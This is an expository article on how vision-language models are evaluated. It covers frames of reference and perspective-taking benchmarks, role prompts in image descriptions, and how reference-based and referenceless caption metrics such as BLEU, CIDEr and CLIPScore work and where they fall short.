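Suppose a test includes the question "Is the ball to the left of the car?" and its answer key, written from the viewer's frame, gives "no". A model that answers "yes" from the woman's point of view is marked wrong even though it interpreted the scene correctly. The answer "no" is marked correct whether the model used the viewer's frame or the car's, or guessed.

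Objects without a front cause a further problem, even when everyone uses the viewer's frame. When a red ball lies beyond a blue one, English speakers say the red ball is behind the blue one. Hausa speakers usually say it is in front, because they treat the blue ball as facing the same way as the viewer. Tamil speakers tend to rotate the viewer's directions by 180 degrees, which swaps left and right. Scoring with an answer key translated from English could therefore count a normal Hausa or Tamil answer as wrong.

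### The COMFORT test

Zhang and colleagues built a test called COMFORT to find out which frames VLMs use. Its main part contains computer-generated pictures of a basketball, a woman and one of ten objects with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa. The basketball moves around that object in steps of 10 degrees, which gives 36 positions. For each picture, the model answers yes or no to questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" The question either names no frame or begins with a phrase such as "From the car's viewpoint". "Yes" is correct when the ball lies anywhere in the half-circle centred on the named direction. With changes of colour, size and camera position, there are 57,600 English test cases.

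The researchers tested nine models. When the question specified no frame, six models clearly preferred the viewer's frame, as English speakers do, and three had no clear preference. When the question specified the viewer's frame, the best model answered 85.6% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o 78.3%. When it specified the woman's frame or the car's, all nine were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o averaged 60.3% over the three frames, which implies an average of about 51% for the woman's and the car's.

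Naming the frame gave each question one right answer, but it did not help these models find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, since people describing pictures on a screen naturally use the viewer's frame. They also asked GPT-4o the question in 109 languages without naming a frame, and it followed the English convention in both Tamil and Hausa. A program translated the questions, so odd wording may explain part of this result, but the result fits broader evidence that models carry patterns from English into other languages.

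### Perspective-taking in 2025 and 2026

The models tested with COMFORT are now old, and later tests have had mixed results. Some of the lowest scores are in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers photographed a card with characters such as "81" on it and a toy monkey on the far side, then asked what the monkey sees. The expected answer is "18", which is how "81" looks upside down. Across 103 publicly available models, mostly older ones, only 9.0% of answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Three-quarters of the answers repeated the camera's view.

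Control questions showed that 24 of these models correctly recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey sees something different. They turned the characters around correctly 26.1% of the time when the question did not involve the monkey, and gave the monkey's view correctly only 10.3% of the time. The answer key's "18" is correct if the card lies flat between the camera and the monkey, but in the paper the monkey faces the card's back, where it would presumably see no characters.

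Newer models have improved on some spatial tasks. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of one scene. On one of its three-dimensional tasks, accuracy rose from 6% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.8. Taking another person's viewpoint remains difficult for most models. In the Director Task, which psychologists first used with people, a "director" asks for an object, and the right choice depends on which objects the director can see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tested nine models on 12 such scenes. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, answered the key question correctly in none of the scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Gemini 3.0 Pro in all 12.

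These scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The nine models answered correctly in 13 of 108 trials (12.0%). *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports the same starting figure for nine models in an earlier version of the task, and a rise to 59.3% when the models first had to say which blocks the director could see. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the models did not use the director's viewpoint without a reminder.

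The strictest recent test of frames of reference is in *FrameEvidence* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The test used 48 groups of three questions. Within each group, the images and the two objects stayed the same, but the first question used the camera's frame, the second a named object's frame, and the third a direction in the surroundings. The three correct answers were never all the same, so a model could not get a whole group right by repeating one answer. GPT-5.6 did best, with all three answers right in 5 groups, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in at most 3. Guessing would get all three right in 1.6% of groups. One person answered a sample of the benchmark's questions and got 98.4% right, but Luo and colleagues have no record of the sample's size.

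These models can probably do better than their *FrameEvidence* results suggest, because GPT-5.6 ran with low reasoning effort and Claude had room for only about a sentence of output. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also includes an error by GPT-6 Astra, which was asked where a child would be facing after a quarter turn to the right. It answered that the child would face a woman's left side, when the child would not be facing her at all. This example was chosen because the model failed, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

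As of late 2026, a model's good score on questions about left and right from the viewer's position is still weak evidence that it can answer them from anyone else's. Evaluators should report the scores for each viewpoint separately, because an average hides the difference.

### Fixing the frame in words

A few extra words are usually enough to show which frame a description uses. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) gives three ways of saying where a cup is: "to my left", "to the north" and "in front of the toaster". Each has one meaning if the reader knows who is speaking and which way the toaster faces. In a description of a picture, "to our left" means the viewers' left. Adding "from where the woman stands" to "The ball is to the left of the car" lets a marker check the description without guessing whose left is meant.

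English names left and right parts of the body from the person's own viewpoint. When Panofsky describes the woman in Maffei's painting as holding a sword in her left hand, he means her own left. If she faces the viewer, the sword is on the right of the canvas, and a description that put it "on the left" would give a blind reader a reversed picture. In directions for blind walkers, "left" has to mean the walker's own left, which may differ from the left of a photograph taken in another direction.

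Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, object that people rarely phrase questions so carefully. Someone who asks a robot to find the plant to the right of the sofa will not usually say whose right they mean. If the sofa faces the speaker, there may be one plant on the speaker's right and another on the sofa's own right. The researchers therefore train models to give both readings, for example that a plant is to the left of the sofa for the viewer and to its right from the sofa's point of view.

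This is a good objection to tests that state the frame in every question, since they never show how a model handles an ordinary request. But it doesn't justify an answer key that assumes one unstated frame. A test could ask the ambiguous question and accept any answer that states its frame and is correct in it.

Vague questions can also make a model's vision look worse than it is. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged three-dimensional relations correctly in 85.7% of cases. It scored 96.3% when the objects' positions in the flat image suggested the right answer and 75.0% when they suggested the wrong one. When the question stated the thresholds that decide whether a relation holds, overall accuracy rose to 93.2%, eliminating about half of the errors. Accuracy on the misleading cases rose only to 87.3%, which suggests that vague wording does not explain all of the difficulty.

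### Describing an image in a role

Many people now put a role in a prompt, such as "You are a professional chef", and expect a description that suits the role. Farzulla's self-corrected study, *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026), examined what models report about the objects in a picture and their uses, which psychologists call affordances. For the same dining table, a model with no special role mentioned meals, work and socialising, but when given the role of a security professional, it answered "Barrier".

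An earlier version of the paper used seven prompts on 479 COCO photographs. The prompts included a chef, a security professional, a child and a wheelchair user. It measured how alike two answers were by their word overlap, called Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = words that appear in both answers / words that appear in either answer

"Chair for sitting" and "chair for blocking" share two of their four distinct words, so J = 0.5. The average J between roles was only about 0.095, from which the paper concluded that more than 90% of a scene's description depends on context.

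In the September 2026 revision, Farzulla went back to the raw answers of the main model, a version of Qwen. Of the 3,213 answers that the program could read, 363 were empty lists, and 307 of those came from the chef prompt. An empty list has no words, so the 2,037 comparisons that involved one, out of 9,244, had counted as zero overlap. Without them, average overlap rises to 0.121.

The empty lists also explain much of a pattern that a statistical analysis had found to be almost entirely specific to the chef role. The earlier paper interpreted this pattern as a distinct way of representing food and cooking. It became much weaker once the empty lists were removed, and Farzulla withdrew the interpretation.

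An overlap of 0.121 is still low, but the old data don't show that the roles caused this. The old prompts differed in what they requested as well as in the roles they named. Two answers to the same prompt might also share few words, because a model chooses its words partly at random and the formula counts "couch" and "sofa" as unrelated.

Farzulla's new experiment measured these other sources of difference directly. It used 48 new photographs and four roles: adult observer, professional chef, security professional and wheelchair user. The task in every role was to name three visible objects in order of relevance and give a use for each. Farzulla wrote the request in two wordings and ran each with two random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices. This gave 48 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 768 requests for each of two small open models.

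To compare answers by meaning, Farzulla converted each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a language model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The distance between two answers is zero when their lists point in the same direction. On each image there were 24 pairs of answers that differed only in role, eight that differed only in wording, and eight that differed only in seed. The main result for an image is:

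average distance between roles − average distance between wordings

A positive result means changing the role altered the answers more than rephrasing the request did. Farzulla averaged the results over the images for which all 16 answers were usable.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with 16 usable answers | 37 | 32 |
| Distance between roles | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Distance between wordings | 0.300 | 0.311 |
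| Distance between seeds | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Role minus wording (95% interval) | 0.0146 (−0.0003 to 0.0295) | −0.0266 (−0.0412 to −0.0121) |
| Role minus seed (95% interval) | 0.0205 (0.0095 to 0.0314) | −0.0569 (−0.0754 to −0.0384) |

For Qwen, roles changed the answers slightly more than rewording did, but the result is borderline. The interval for the difference includes zero, though two alternative calculations put its lower end just above zero. For LLaVA, roles changed the answers less than rewording did, and less than rerunning the same prompt with another seed. By comparison, the distance between answers about two different photographs was about 0.86 for both models.

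In the LLaVA results, the pairs of answers that differed in role or wording shared a seed, which may have made them more alike than two independent answers would be. If so, comparing them with pairs that differed in seed somewhat understates the effect of role. The comparison between role and wording doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of pair shared a seed.

The experiment is strong evidence against interpreting low overlap as a difference in perspective, but weaker evidence that roles have little effect. It used only two small models and two wordings. The prompts also told the model to give an ordinary use when the role suggested nothing special, and the photographs were a random sample of everyday scenes. A chef's expertise has little bearing on a picture of a street, for example. Roles might have more effect with pictures of kitchens, or with stronger models.

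Some evidence on stronger models comes from *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), which gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol written descriptions of people and found that the models rarely answered as those people would. It counted a result for a role only if the model could do the task without a role, and it repeated 10% of the requests to check that the answers were stable.

### When a difference counts as perspective

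A difference between two descriptions is evidence of perspective only if it is larger than the differences that arise without any change of perspective. These differences have at least three sources. A model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the request. People with the same task also describe the same picture differently, as five Dutch workers did with the Tuileries Garden. Farzulla's experiment measures both kinds of variation in the model but has no data on people.

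Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, supply a way to include human disagreement. They collected answers from 2,043 people and 18 models to 15 tasks about 40 photographs, such as describing the scene, saying where one could sit, and saying how safe one would feel there. Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far a model's answers were from people's on a scale set by the people themselves:

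HCD = (d − LB) / (UB − LB)

HCD stands for human-calibrated cosine distance, and d is the typical distance between the model's answers and the human ones. LB, the lower bound, is how far one person's answer typically is from the average of the other people's answers about the same photograph. UB, the upper bound, is close to the largest distance between people's answers about one photograph and the average answer about another. If LB is 0.3, UB is 0.8 and d is 0.4, then HCD = (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to one another, and 1 means that they are about as far from people's as answers about a different photograph would be.

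On basic tasks such as naming the type of place, the models' average was about 0.18. It was about 0.17 higher for tasks about action, which included explaining to a blind person how to walk through the scene. Better prompts brought the models closer to people on questions about emotions and the senses, but not on questions about action, where newer models also did no better. The 18 models were from 2025 or earlier, so this may have changed.

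The human baseline also depends on who the people are. About 93% of Rosenberg and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, so a model that described a scene as Japanese people do might look less human on this scale. To test an assigned role, researchers would need several real chefs and several wheelchair users to describe the same photographs. Descriptions would have to differ more between the two groups than within each group. A model in the role of a chef should then describe the photographs more like the chefs than like the wheelchair users, however the prompt is worded.

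Spatial answers need a similar check, even though they can be scored as right or wrong. Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 twice on identical questions, and 46.5% of its answers changed. In a separate run with three worked examples, the model changed its answer for 94 of the 144 pairs of questions that differed only in frame, but it answered both questions correctly in only 27 pairs. Counting changed answers as perspective-taking would have made the model look far better than it was.

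An average distance can also miss a difference that matters. A description of the pharmacy entrance for a wheelchair user might differ from the ordinary one only by adding the height of the step, and the two embeddings would be nearly the same. Counting how often the detail appears would be better. If, over several wordings and repeated runs, the height of the step appears in 18 of 20 answers written for a wheelchair user and in 3 of 20 written for an adult observer, the role has made a difference that a wheelchair user would notice, however similar the texts are overall.

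## Scoring by overlap with reference texts

To count how often a description gives the height of the pharmacy's step, someone first has to decide that the step matters. With reference-based metrics, the people who write the reference texts make that decision. The two best-known, BLEU and CIDEr, both count the runs of words that a model's text shares with the reference texts.

### How BLEU works

BLEU divides a text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and calculates what share of them also occur in the references. For n-grams of one length, this share is called the clipped precision:

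Pₙ = Σₖ min(h(k, c), maxⱼ h(k, sⱼ)) / Σₖ h(k, c)

Here c is the model's caption, s₁, s₂, … are the references, and k runs over the distinct n-grams in the caption. The count h(k, c) is the number of times k occurs in c. Clipping takes the smaller of two counts, which limits the credit for an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference that contains it most often.

Precision by itself favours short captions, because a writer who says little makes few unmatched n-grams. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty:

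b = 1 if l > r, and b = e^(1 − r/l) otherwise

The length of the caption is l, and r is the length of whichever reference is closest to it in length. The final score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions:

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The usual version is BLEU-4, which uses n-grams of one to four words.

The three captions of toy figures in front of a pyramid show what overlap scoring measures. Suppose a model writes "A pyramid with statues of ancient kings", and the references are "Lego figures in the middle of the desert" and "Some people and a dog in front of an old monument".

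1. The model's caption has seven words. "A" occurs in the caption about the dog and "of" occurs in both references, but the other five words occur in neither. P₁ is 2/7, or 0.286.
2. No run of two or more words occurs in either reference, so P₂, P₃ and P₄ are all 0.
3. The reference closest in length has eight words, so b = e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867.
4. BLEU-1 is 0.867 × 0.286 = 0.248, and BLEU-4 is 0.

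The only matches are "a" and "of", neither of which describes the picture. The word "the" repeated seven times would also score 0.248 on BLEU-1, because one reference contains "the" twice, so two of the seven words would count, and the length would be the same. The other two captions, about Lego and the dog, score about the same, at 0.25 and 0.27. For comparison, the extra human captions that Chen and colleagues collected for COCO averaged 0.663 on BLEU-1 against five references.

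A BLEU-4 score of zero is common for single sentences because few captions share four consecutive words with a reference. Chen and colleagues note that BLEU works better over a large collection of texts, where there are many matches to count. A system's good BLEU score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one of its captions.

### How CIDEr weights the words

CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) gives less weight to words like "a" and "of". Each n-gram k in a text s receives a weight:

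g(k, s) = (h(k, s) / Σ h(·, s)) × log(|I| / |Iₖ|)

The first factor is the share of the text's n-grams that are k. In the second, |I| is the number of images in the test set and |Iₖ| is the number of images whose references contain k. A word that occurs in the references of every image gets a weight of log 1 = 0, while a rare word gets a high weight. The score for n-grams of length n is the average similarity between the caption and its references:

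CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ (gₙ(c) · gₙ(sⱼ)) / (‖gₙ(c)‖ × ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖)

Here m is the number of references, and gₙ(c) is the list of weights for all the n-grams of length n in the caption. The dot product multiplies the caption's weight for each n-gram by the reference's weight for it and adds up the results. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The fraction is 0 when the two texts share no n-gram with a nonzero weight, and 1 when they contain the same n-grams in the same proportions. CIDEr is the average of CIDEr₁, CIDEr₂, CIDEr₃ and CIDEr₄.

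The pyramid caption's score depends on the rest of the test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 images, and "a" occurs in the references of all of them, each of the other function words in the references of 500, and each remaining word in the references of 10. The weights, before multiplying by the first factor, are then 0, 0.69 and 4.61. "A" no longer counts, and the match on "of" gives a similarity of about 0.005 with each reference. The longer n-grams add nothing, so CIDEr is about 0.001.

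The COCO server uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which multiplies scores by ten, limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions whose length differs from the references'. The pyramid caption would get about 0.01 on that scale, where Chen and colleagues' human captions averaged 0.854. The low score correctly reflects that the three captions have no content in common, and is misleading only if taken as a measure of how good the pyramid caption is.

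### The consensus assumption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the image. They warned that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". When people chose the better of two captions for an image, they often picked one longer than the caption closest to what people had written. Using CIDEr to measure quality therefore assumes that a good caption resembles what most people would write.

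The best defence of this assumption is that consensus filters out eccentric and mistaken texts. Vedantam and colleagues collected 48 captions of a photograph of someone fishing from a canoe and used CIDEr to score each one against the other 47. The top caption was "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake." The caption in 47th place was "A man is rowing a man in a river." This ranking didn't require anyone to check the captions against the photograph or decide how much grammar should count compared with accuracy.

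Consensus also shows what people tend to notice. Chen and colleagues found that people describing a picture of an elephant will very probably use the word "elephant" but are inconsistent in using a word like "bright". Because CIDEr averages over references, a word that nine writers in ten use adds far more to a caption's score than a word that only one uses, if both are equally rare across the dataset. The number of people who mention an object thus serves as a measure of its importance, so researchers do not have to list the important objects themselves.

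This defence is stronger for detecting wrong captions than for choosing between right ones. Vedantam and colleagues showed workers one reference and two candidate captions, without the image, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They repeated this with 48 references per image and took the majority choice. When one candidate was a human caption of a different image, CIDEr agreed with the majority 99.7% of the time. When both were human captions of the right image, it agreed 71.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

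In the fishing example, "A lone fisherman sits in a canoe with a pole in the water" ranked 46th, below "A man is fishing in the sea by a forest" in 40th place, although most of the writers had called the water a lake. The lower-ranked caption seems accurate and has more detail, but it uses words that few other writers chose.

Some of the consensus also came from the instructions. Workers had to write reference descriptions that other people were also likely to give. One example of unacceptable work came with the explanation that others probably would not describe the scene the same way. References collected under this rule will agree more than people normally would, and a model that learns to match them also learns to follow the rule.

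### Agreement with human ratings

In their survey of captioning metrics, Berger and colleagues also tested how well 20 of the metrics agree with people. They calculated the correlation between each metric's scores and human ratings in existing collections of captions. For captions that people had corrected, they counted how often each metric scored the corrected version higher than the original.

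| Metric | What it compares with the references | Flickr8k-Expert | THumB | Polaris | Higher score for the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | runs of one to four words | 0.308 | 0.104 | 0.462 | 49.8% |
| ROUGE | longest shared sequence of words | 0.323 | 0.187 | 0.462 | 53.1% |
| METEOR | words, including synonyms | 0.418 | 0.185 | 0.512 | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | runs of words, weighted by rarity | 0.439 | 0.224 | 0.521 | 54.3% |
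| SPICE | objects, attributes and relations | 0.449 | 0.210 | 0.509 | 67.6% |
| MPNetScore | embeddings of whole sentences | 0.547 | 0.404 | 0.536 | 72.7% |

Each of the three middle columns covers a different collection of ratings. Correlations can be compared only within a column, because Berger and colleagues used a different type of correlation for THumB. In the last column, BLEU-4 did no better than chance. A corrected caption may differ from the original by only one word, and if the references don't contain that word, the matches don't change.

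MPNetScore uses the same references as the other five metrics but compares the meaning of whole sentences. It does better in every column, so some of the weakness of BLEU and CIDEr comes from counting words. The improvement is large on THumB but very small on Polaris, where CIDEr reaches 0.521 and MPNetScore 0.536.

Comparing meanings cannot help when the references leave something out. In one of Berger and colleagues' examples, a caption correctly mentions a blanket, but none of the references do. Polos, a reference-based metric trained on human ratings, gave the caption a low score, a metric that uses no references gave it a high one, and people rated it in between. Berger and colleagues combined several metrics of both types into one score. It had the highest correlation with human ratings in all five of their collections, but its lead over the next best metric was only 0.002 to 0.021.

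These correlations also don't measure whether a metric accounts for context. Berger and colleagues limited their tests to descriptions that replace the image, because the raters had mostly judged whether a text was accurate without adding anything the image did not show. The raters did not know what page a description was for or who would read it. A metric could agree with them perfectly and still give the gazebo description the same score in the article on gazebos and the article on sculpture.

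An older study gives concrete cases of correct captions with low scores. Hu, Misra and van der Maaten (2019), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)*, asked people to rate the correctness of captions by UpDown, then a leading captioning system, from 1 to 5. Three captions that people rated 4 had very low CIDEr-D scores:

| Caption | Correctness | CIDEr-D × 100 |
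|---|---|---|
| A street with a clock on the side of the street. | 4.0 | 11.73 |
| A person on skis in the air on a snowy slope. | 4.0 | 4.82 |
| A couple of zebra standing next to each other. | 4.0 | 3.99 |

On this scale, human captions averaged 85.4 and UpDown's captions averaged 105.4. Hu and colleagues chose these three cases to make a point, but they also found that BLEU, CIDEr-D, METEOR and SPICE scores had little relation to correctness across the captions people rated.

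In one proposed alternative to comparing captions with references, a system gets a sentence and two similar photographs and has to choose the photograph that the sentence describes. The best of three captioning systems chose correctly 84.3% of the time. People scored 100%, because the researchers kept only the examples that two people had both answered correctly. All three systems had beaten people on nearly all of the captioning metrics. The test measures whether a system can match details in a sentence to details in a picture, but not whether it would mention those details in its own captions.

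### References from several contexts

Most reference sets come from people who saw only the image. If the writers also saw the page where it appeared, the references could reflect what readers of that page need, but the score would then depend on which references the metric uses. CIDEr averages over all the references for an image, while METEOR and ROUGE use the best match. BLEU takes the best match separately for each n-gram, so a caption can earn credit for "gazebo" from one reference and "sculpture" from another.

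Suppose a test includes the photograph of the park with a gazebo and a sculpture. Half of the photograph's references come from the article on gazebos and half from the article on sculpture. The evaluator wants a description for the sculpture article. The table gives invented similarity scores, from 0 to 1, between three model texts and each set of references.

| Model's text | Similarity to gazebo references | Similarity to sculpture references | Average of all | Best match |
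|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gazebo with a domed roof | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| A sculpture on a pedestal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| A park with a gazebo and a sculpture | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The average gives the highest score to the general text, which suits neither article especially well. The average also depends on how many references each article contributed. If three-quarters of them came from the article on gazebos, the gazebo text would score 0.475 and the sculpture text 0.225. Using the best match removes this dependence, but it gives the gazebo text full marks in an article about sculpture. Only the column for the sculpture references ranks the texts correctly for that article, and an evaluator can use it only if they know which article each reference came from.

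Vedantam and colleagues tried a version of CIDEr that used the best match instead of the average, and it did slightly worse. But their workers had all written for the same unspecified purpose, and the test was meant to find the caption most like the others, for which an average is the natural choice.

Averaging can also put a fuller description at a disadvantage. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) tested a captioning system built to produce consolidated captions, which combine what several people wrote. When the researchers compared its output with each of five human captions and averaged the results, it scored below the best of the other systems, but it scored highest on a metric that uses no reference captions. One likely reason it scored lower with averaging is that a caption covering what five people mentioned includes much that each person left out.

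### References and blind readers

The Wikipedia experiment by Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues produced image descriptions written for particular articles, along with ratings by sighted participants and by blind and low-vision participants. *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024) used this material to test BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE. It treated each description in turn as a model's output and used the other descriptions of the same image in the same article as references, which gave 68 examples. It then correlated each metric's scores with each group's ratings.

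All six metrics' scores had a higher correlation with the sighted participants' ratings than with the BLV participants' ratings, and the correlations with sighted ratings were more often statistically significant. Kapur and Kreiss suggest that length may explain part of the gap, since BLV participants preferred longer descriptions and none of the metrics' scores correlated significantly with length.

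The gap may also come from the references, because the crowd workers who wrote them could see the images and presumably described them as sighted people do. The experiment cannot separate a bias in the formulas from a bias in these texts. Reference writers have to see the image, but they could revise their texts after blind readers comment on them. Random variation also lowers the correlations, because each BLV rating is an average over only four people.

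In a second test, Kapur and Kreiss pooled all the descriptions of each image, whichever article they came from, to make 250 examples. If context matters, the metrics should then agree less with the ratings. METEOR and ROUGE did agree less with both BLV and sighted ratings. These are the metrics that use the best match, so a text could now match a reference from the wrong article, like the gazebo text in the table. BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 agreed less with BLV ratings but not with sighted ones, and BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 agreed more with the ratings.

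Adding references similarly raised the correlations for METEOR, ROUGE, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 and lowered them for BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. Vedantam and colleagues had also found that BLEU-1 became less accurate with more references, and suggested that a larger set gives a caption more chances to match a poor reference. BLEU-1 counts single words, and a large, varied set of references will contain most common words. Collecting more references therefore helps some metrics and harms others, though Kapur and Kreiss warn that few of their descriptions had as many as eight references.

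### Can better references solve the problem?

A defender of reference-based metrics can reply that all these failures come from the references. If the references omit the blanket, the evaluator should collect better ones, and if they come from the wrong article, the evaluator should use ones from the right article. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, whose main target was referenceless metrics, grant that reference-based metrics could reflect context if people wrote the references with the context in mind. A metric that receives only the image and the description, by contrast, has to give the same score in every article. Ananthram and colleagues go further and argue that only references can specify what a particular use requires. That seems too strong, since a question such as "What colour is the square?" also specifies a requirement, but a well-chosen reference is one way to do it.

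The DOCENT dataset contains 1,750 paintings, drawings, sculptures and other works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, each with a reference description that the museum published for visitors who cannot see the work. The descriptions average 251 words and follow the museum's accessibility guidelines, which suggest, for example, comparing colours to temperatures.

Their metric, PoSh, compares a model's text with such a reference in three steps:

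1. A program turns each text into a scene graph, which lists the objects the text mentions, their attributes and the relations between them.
2. For every item in one text's graph, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how clearly the other text states it. If a painting contains several women, the question uses a phrase such as "the woman in white" to identify the right one.
3. The program averages the ratings in each direction. The average for the items in the model's text measures mistakes, and the average for the items in the reference measures omissions. A high score means few mistakes or few omissions.

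This avoids some of the problems of counting words. The model's text doesn't need to use the museum's wording, and text that describes three musicians one by one still matches a reference that calls them a "trio". PoSh also checks which object each detail belongs to. For the painting in which a man beside the central figure pours water, BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE all gave the higher score to a description in which the central figure pours it. PoSh can catch this error because the description attaches the relation "pouring" to the wrong man.

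To test the metric, Ananthram and colleagues had four models describe 100 of the artworks and recruited 24 art history students to judge the descriptions. The students marked individual mistakes and omissions in 300 descriptions, spending about 18 minutes on each, and made 600 pairwise comparisons, spending about five minutes on each. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the students' comparisons.

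| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.458 |
| LLaVA-Critic, an open judge model | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5, given the reference but not the image | 0.511 | 0.421 | 0.540 |
| DCScore, given the reference and the image | 0.541 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| PoSh | 0.519 | 0.581 | 0.599 |

PoSh beat the best open alternative by a modest 0.05 in judging overall quality, though it uses a much smaller language model than LLaVA-Critic does. The students agreed only moderately about overall quality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.459, where 1 is perfect agreement), so no metric could have matched all of them closely. On web photographs from CapArena, LLaVA-Critic's ranking of models was closer to people's than PoSh's was.

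The results show that a language model can compare a long text with a reference much better than SPICE can, but they are weaker evidence that the scores measure usefulness to blind visitors. All the students were sighted, and the interface showed them the museum's text labeled "CORRECT description". To judge overall quality, they were told to choose the better stand-in for that text. This is roughly the same task PoSh performs, so a high correlation between the students' judgments and PoSh's scores is less surprising than a high correlation with blind visitors' ratings would be. Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that involving blind and low-vision people directly would improve future versions.

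Each artwork also has only one reference, by one writer, so differences from that writer's text count against the model. According to the formula, a detail that the museum's text doesn't mention gets a low rating and lowers the model's score for mistakes, even if the detail is true, as in the blanket problem. The students could check such a detail against the artwork, which may be one reason why DCScore, which also uses the image, did better on mistakes.

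GPT-4o, the best of the four models, covered only 50.1% of what the references contained. Nobody knows how much of one museum writer's description a second museum writer would cover, so it is hard to say how much of the missing half is a failure of the model. Scoring a second human description the same way, as Chen and colleagues did for COCO, would provide a human baseline.

The references also serve only one purpose, which is to describe works to blind visitors according to the museum's guidelines. The models' instructions asked for a detailed description of the work's visual elements and did not mention blind visitors or the guidelines, so the models had to meet a standard they had not been given. A good catalogue entry or a good text for children would score badly for reasons unrelated to its quality.

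Covering several purposes would take a lot of writing. Two texts for each of three kinds of reader would mean 10,500 descriptions of about 250 words for DOCENT's artworks, though a set of 100 artworks would need only 600. Each reference would need a label for its purpose and reader, and the model's instructions would have to include the same information, so that the program compared the model's text only with references written for the same task.

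## Scoring the match between image and text without references

Referenceless metrics compare a model's text directly with the image, so no one has to write references. The best known is CLIPScore, which uses a model called CLIP.

### How CLIP learns to match images with texts

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. One part of CLIP turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that an image and its own text have similar embeddings. CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

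Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of N images and their N texts. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768.
2. It calculates the cosine s between every image and every text in the batch. Of the N × N pairings, N are correct and the rest are wrong.
3. For each image i, it turns the cosines into probabilities over the texts: p(j | i) = e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ/τ). The number τ controls how much small differences in the cosine matter.
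4. It adjusts the model to make the correct text more probable for each image and, by the same calculation in the other direction, the correct image more probable for each text.

Suppose a batch has two image-text pairs, and an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own text and 0.20 with the other. With τ at its initial value of 0.07, the correct text gets a probability of 0.81.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words that went with each image. This was inefficient, because people put descriptions, comments and many other kinds of text beside pictures. Matching whole texts with images was easier and taught the model faster. But this matching also means that CLIP learns equally from a description, a headline and a comment. A text only has to fit its own image better than the other 32,767 texts in the batch do, and the training doesn't measure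 whether it would help someone who cannot see the image.

### From CLIP to CLIPScore

In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues use CLIP without any further training. They put the words "A photo depicts" before a caption c, calculate its embedding and that of the image v, and score the pair:

CLIP-S(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The second part replaces any negative cosine with zero. The researchers never saw a negative cosine, and most cosines were between 0 and about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches this range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75.

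A second version, RefCLIPScore, also uses reference texts when they exist. It is the harmonic mean of CLIP-S and the cosine between the caption and the most similar reference. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab / (a + b), so a caption with a CLIP-S of 0.75 scores 0.82 if its best reference cosine is 0.9, and 0.67 if that cosine is 0.6. Because only the best match counts, RefCLIPScore has the same weakness as METEOR and ROUGE when references come from several articles.

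### Where CLIPScore agrees with people

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues compared CLIPScore with reference-based metrics on several collections of human judgments.

| Test | CLIPScore | A reference-based metric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with expert ratings of accuracy (Flickr8K-Expert) | 0.512 | SPICE, 0.449 |
| Correlation with ratings in another collection (Composite) | 0.538 | SPICE, 0.403 |
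| Scoring a true caption above one with a single wrong noun | 87.2% | CIDEr, 82.5% with one reference, 90.6% with four |
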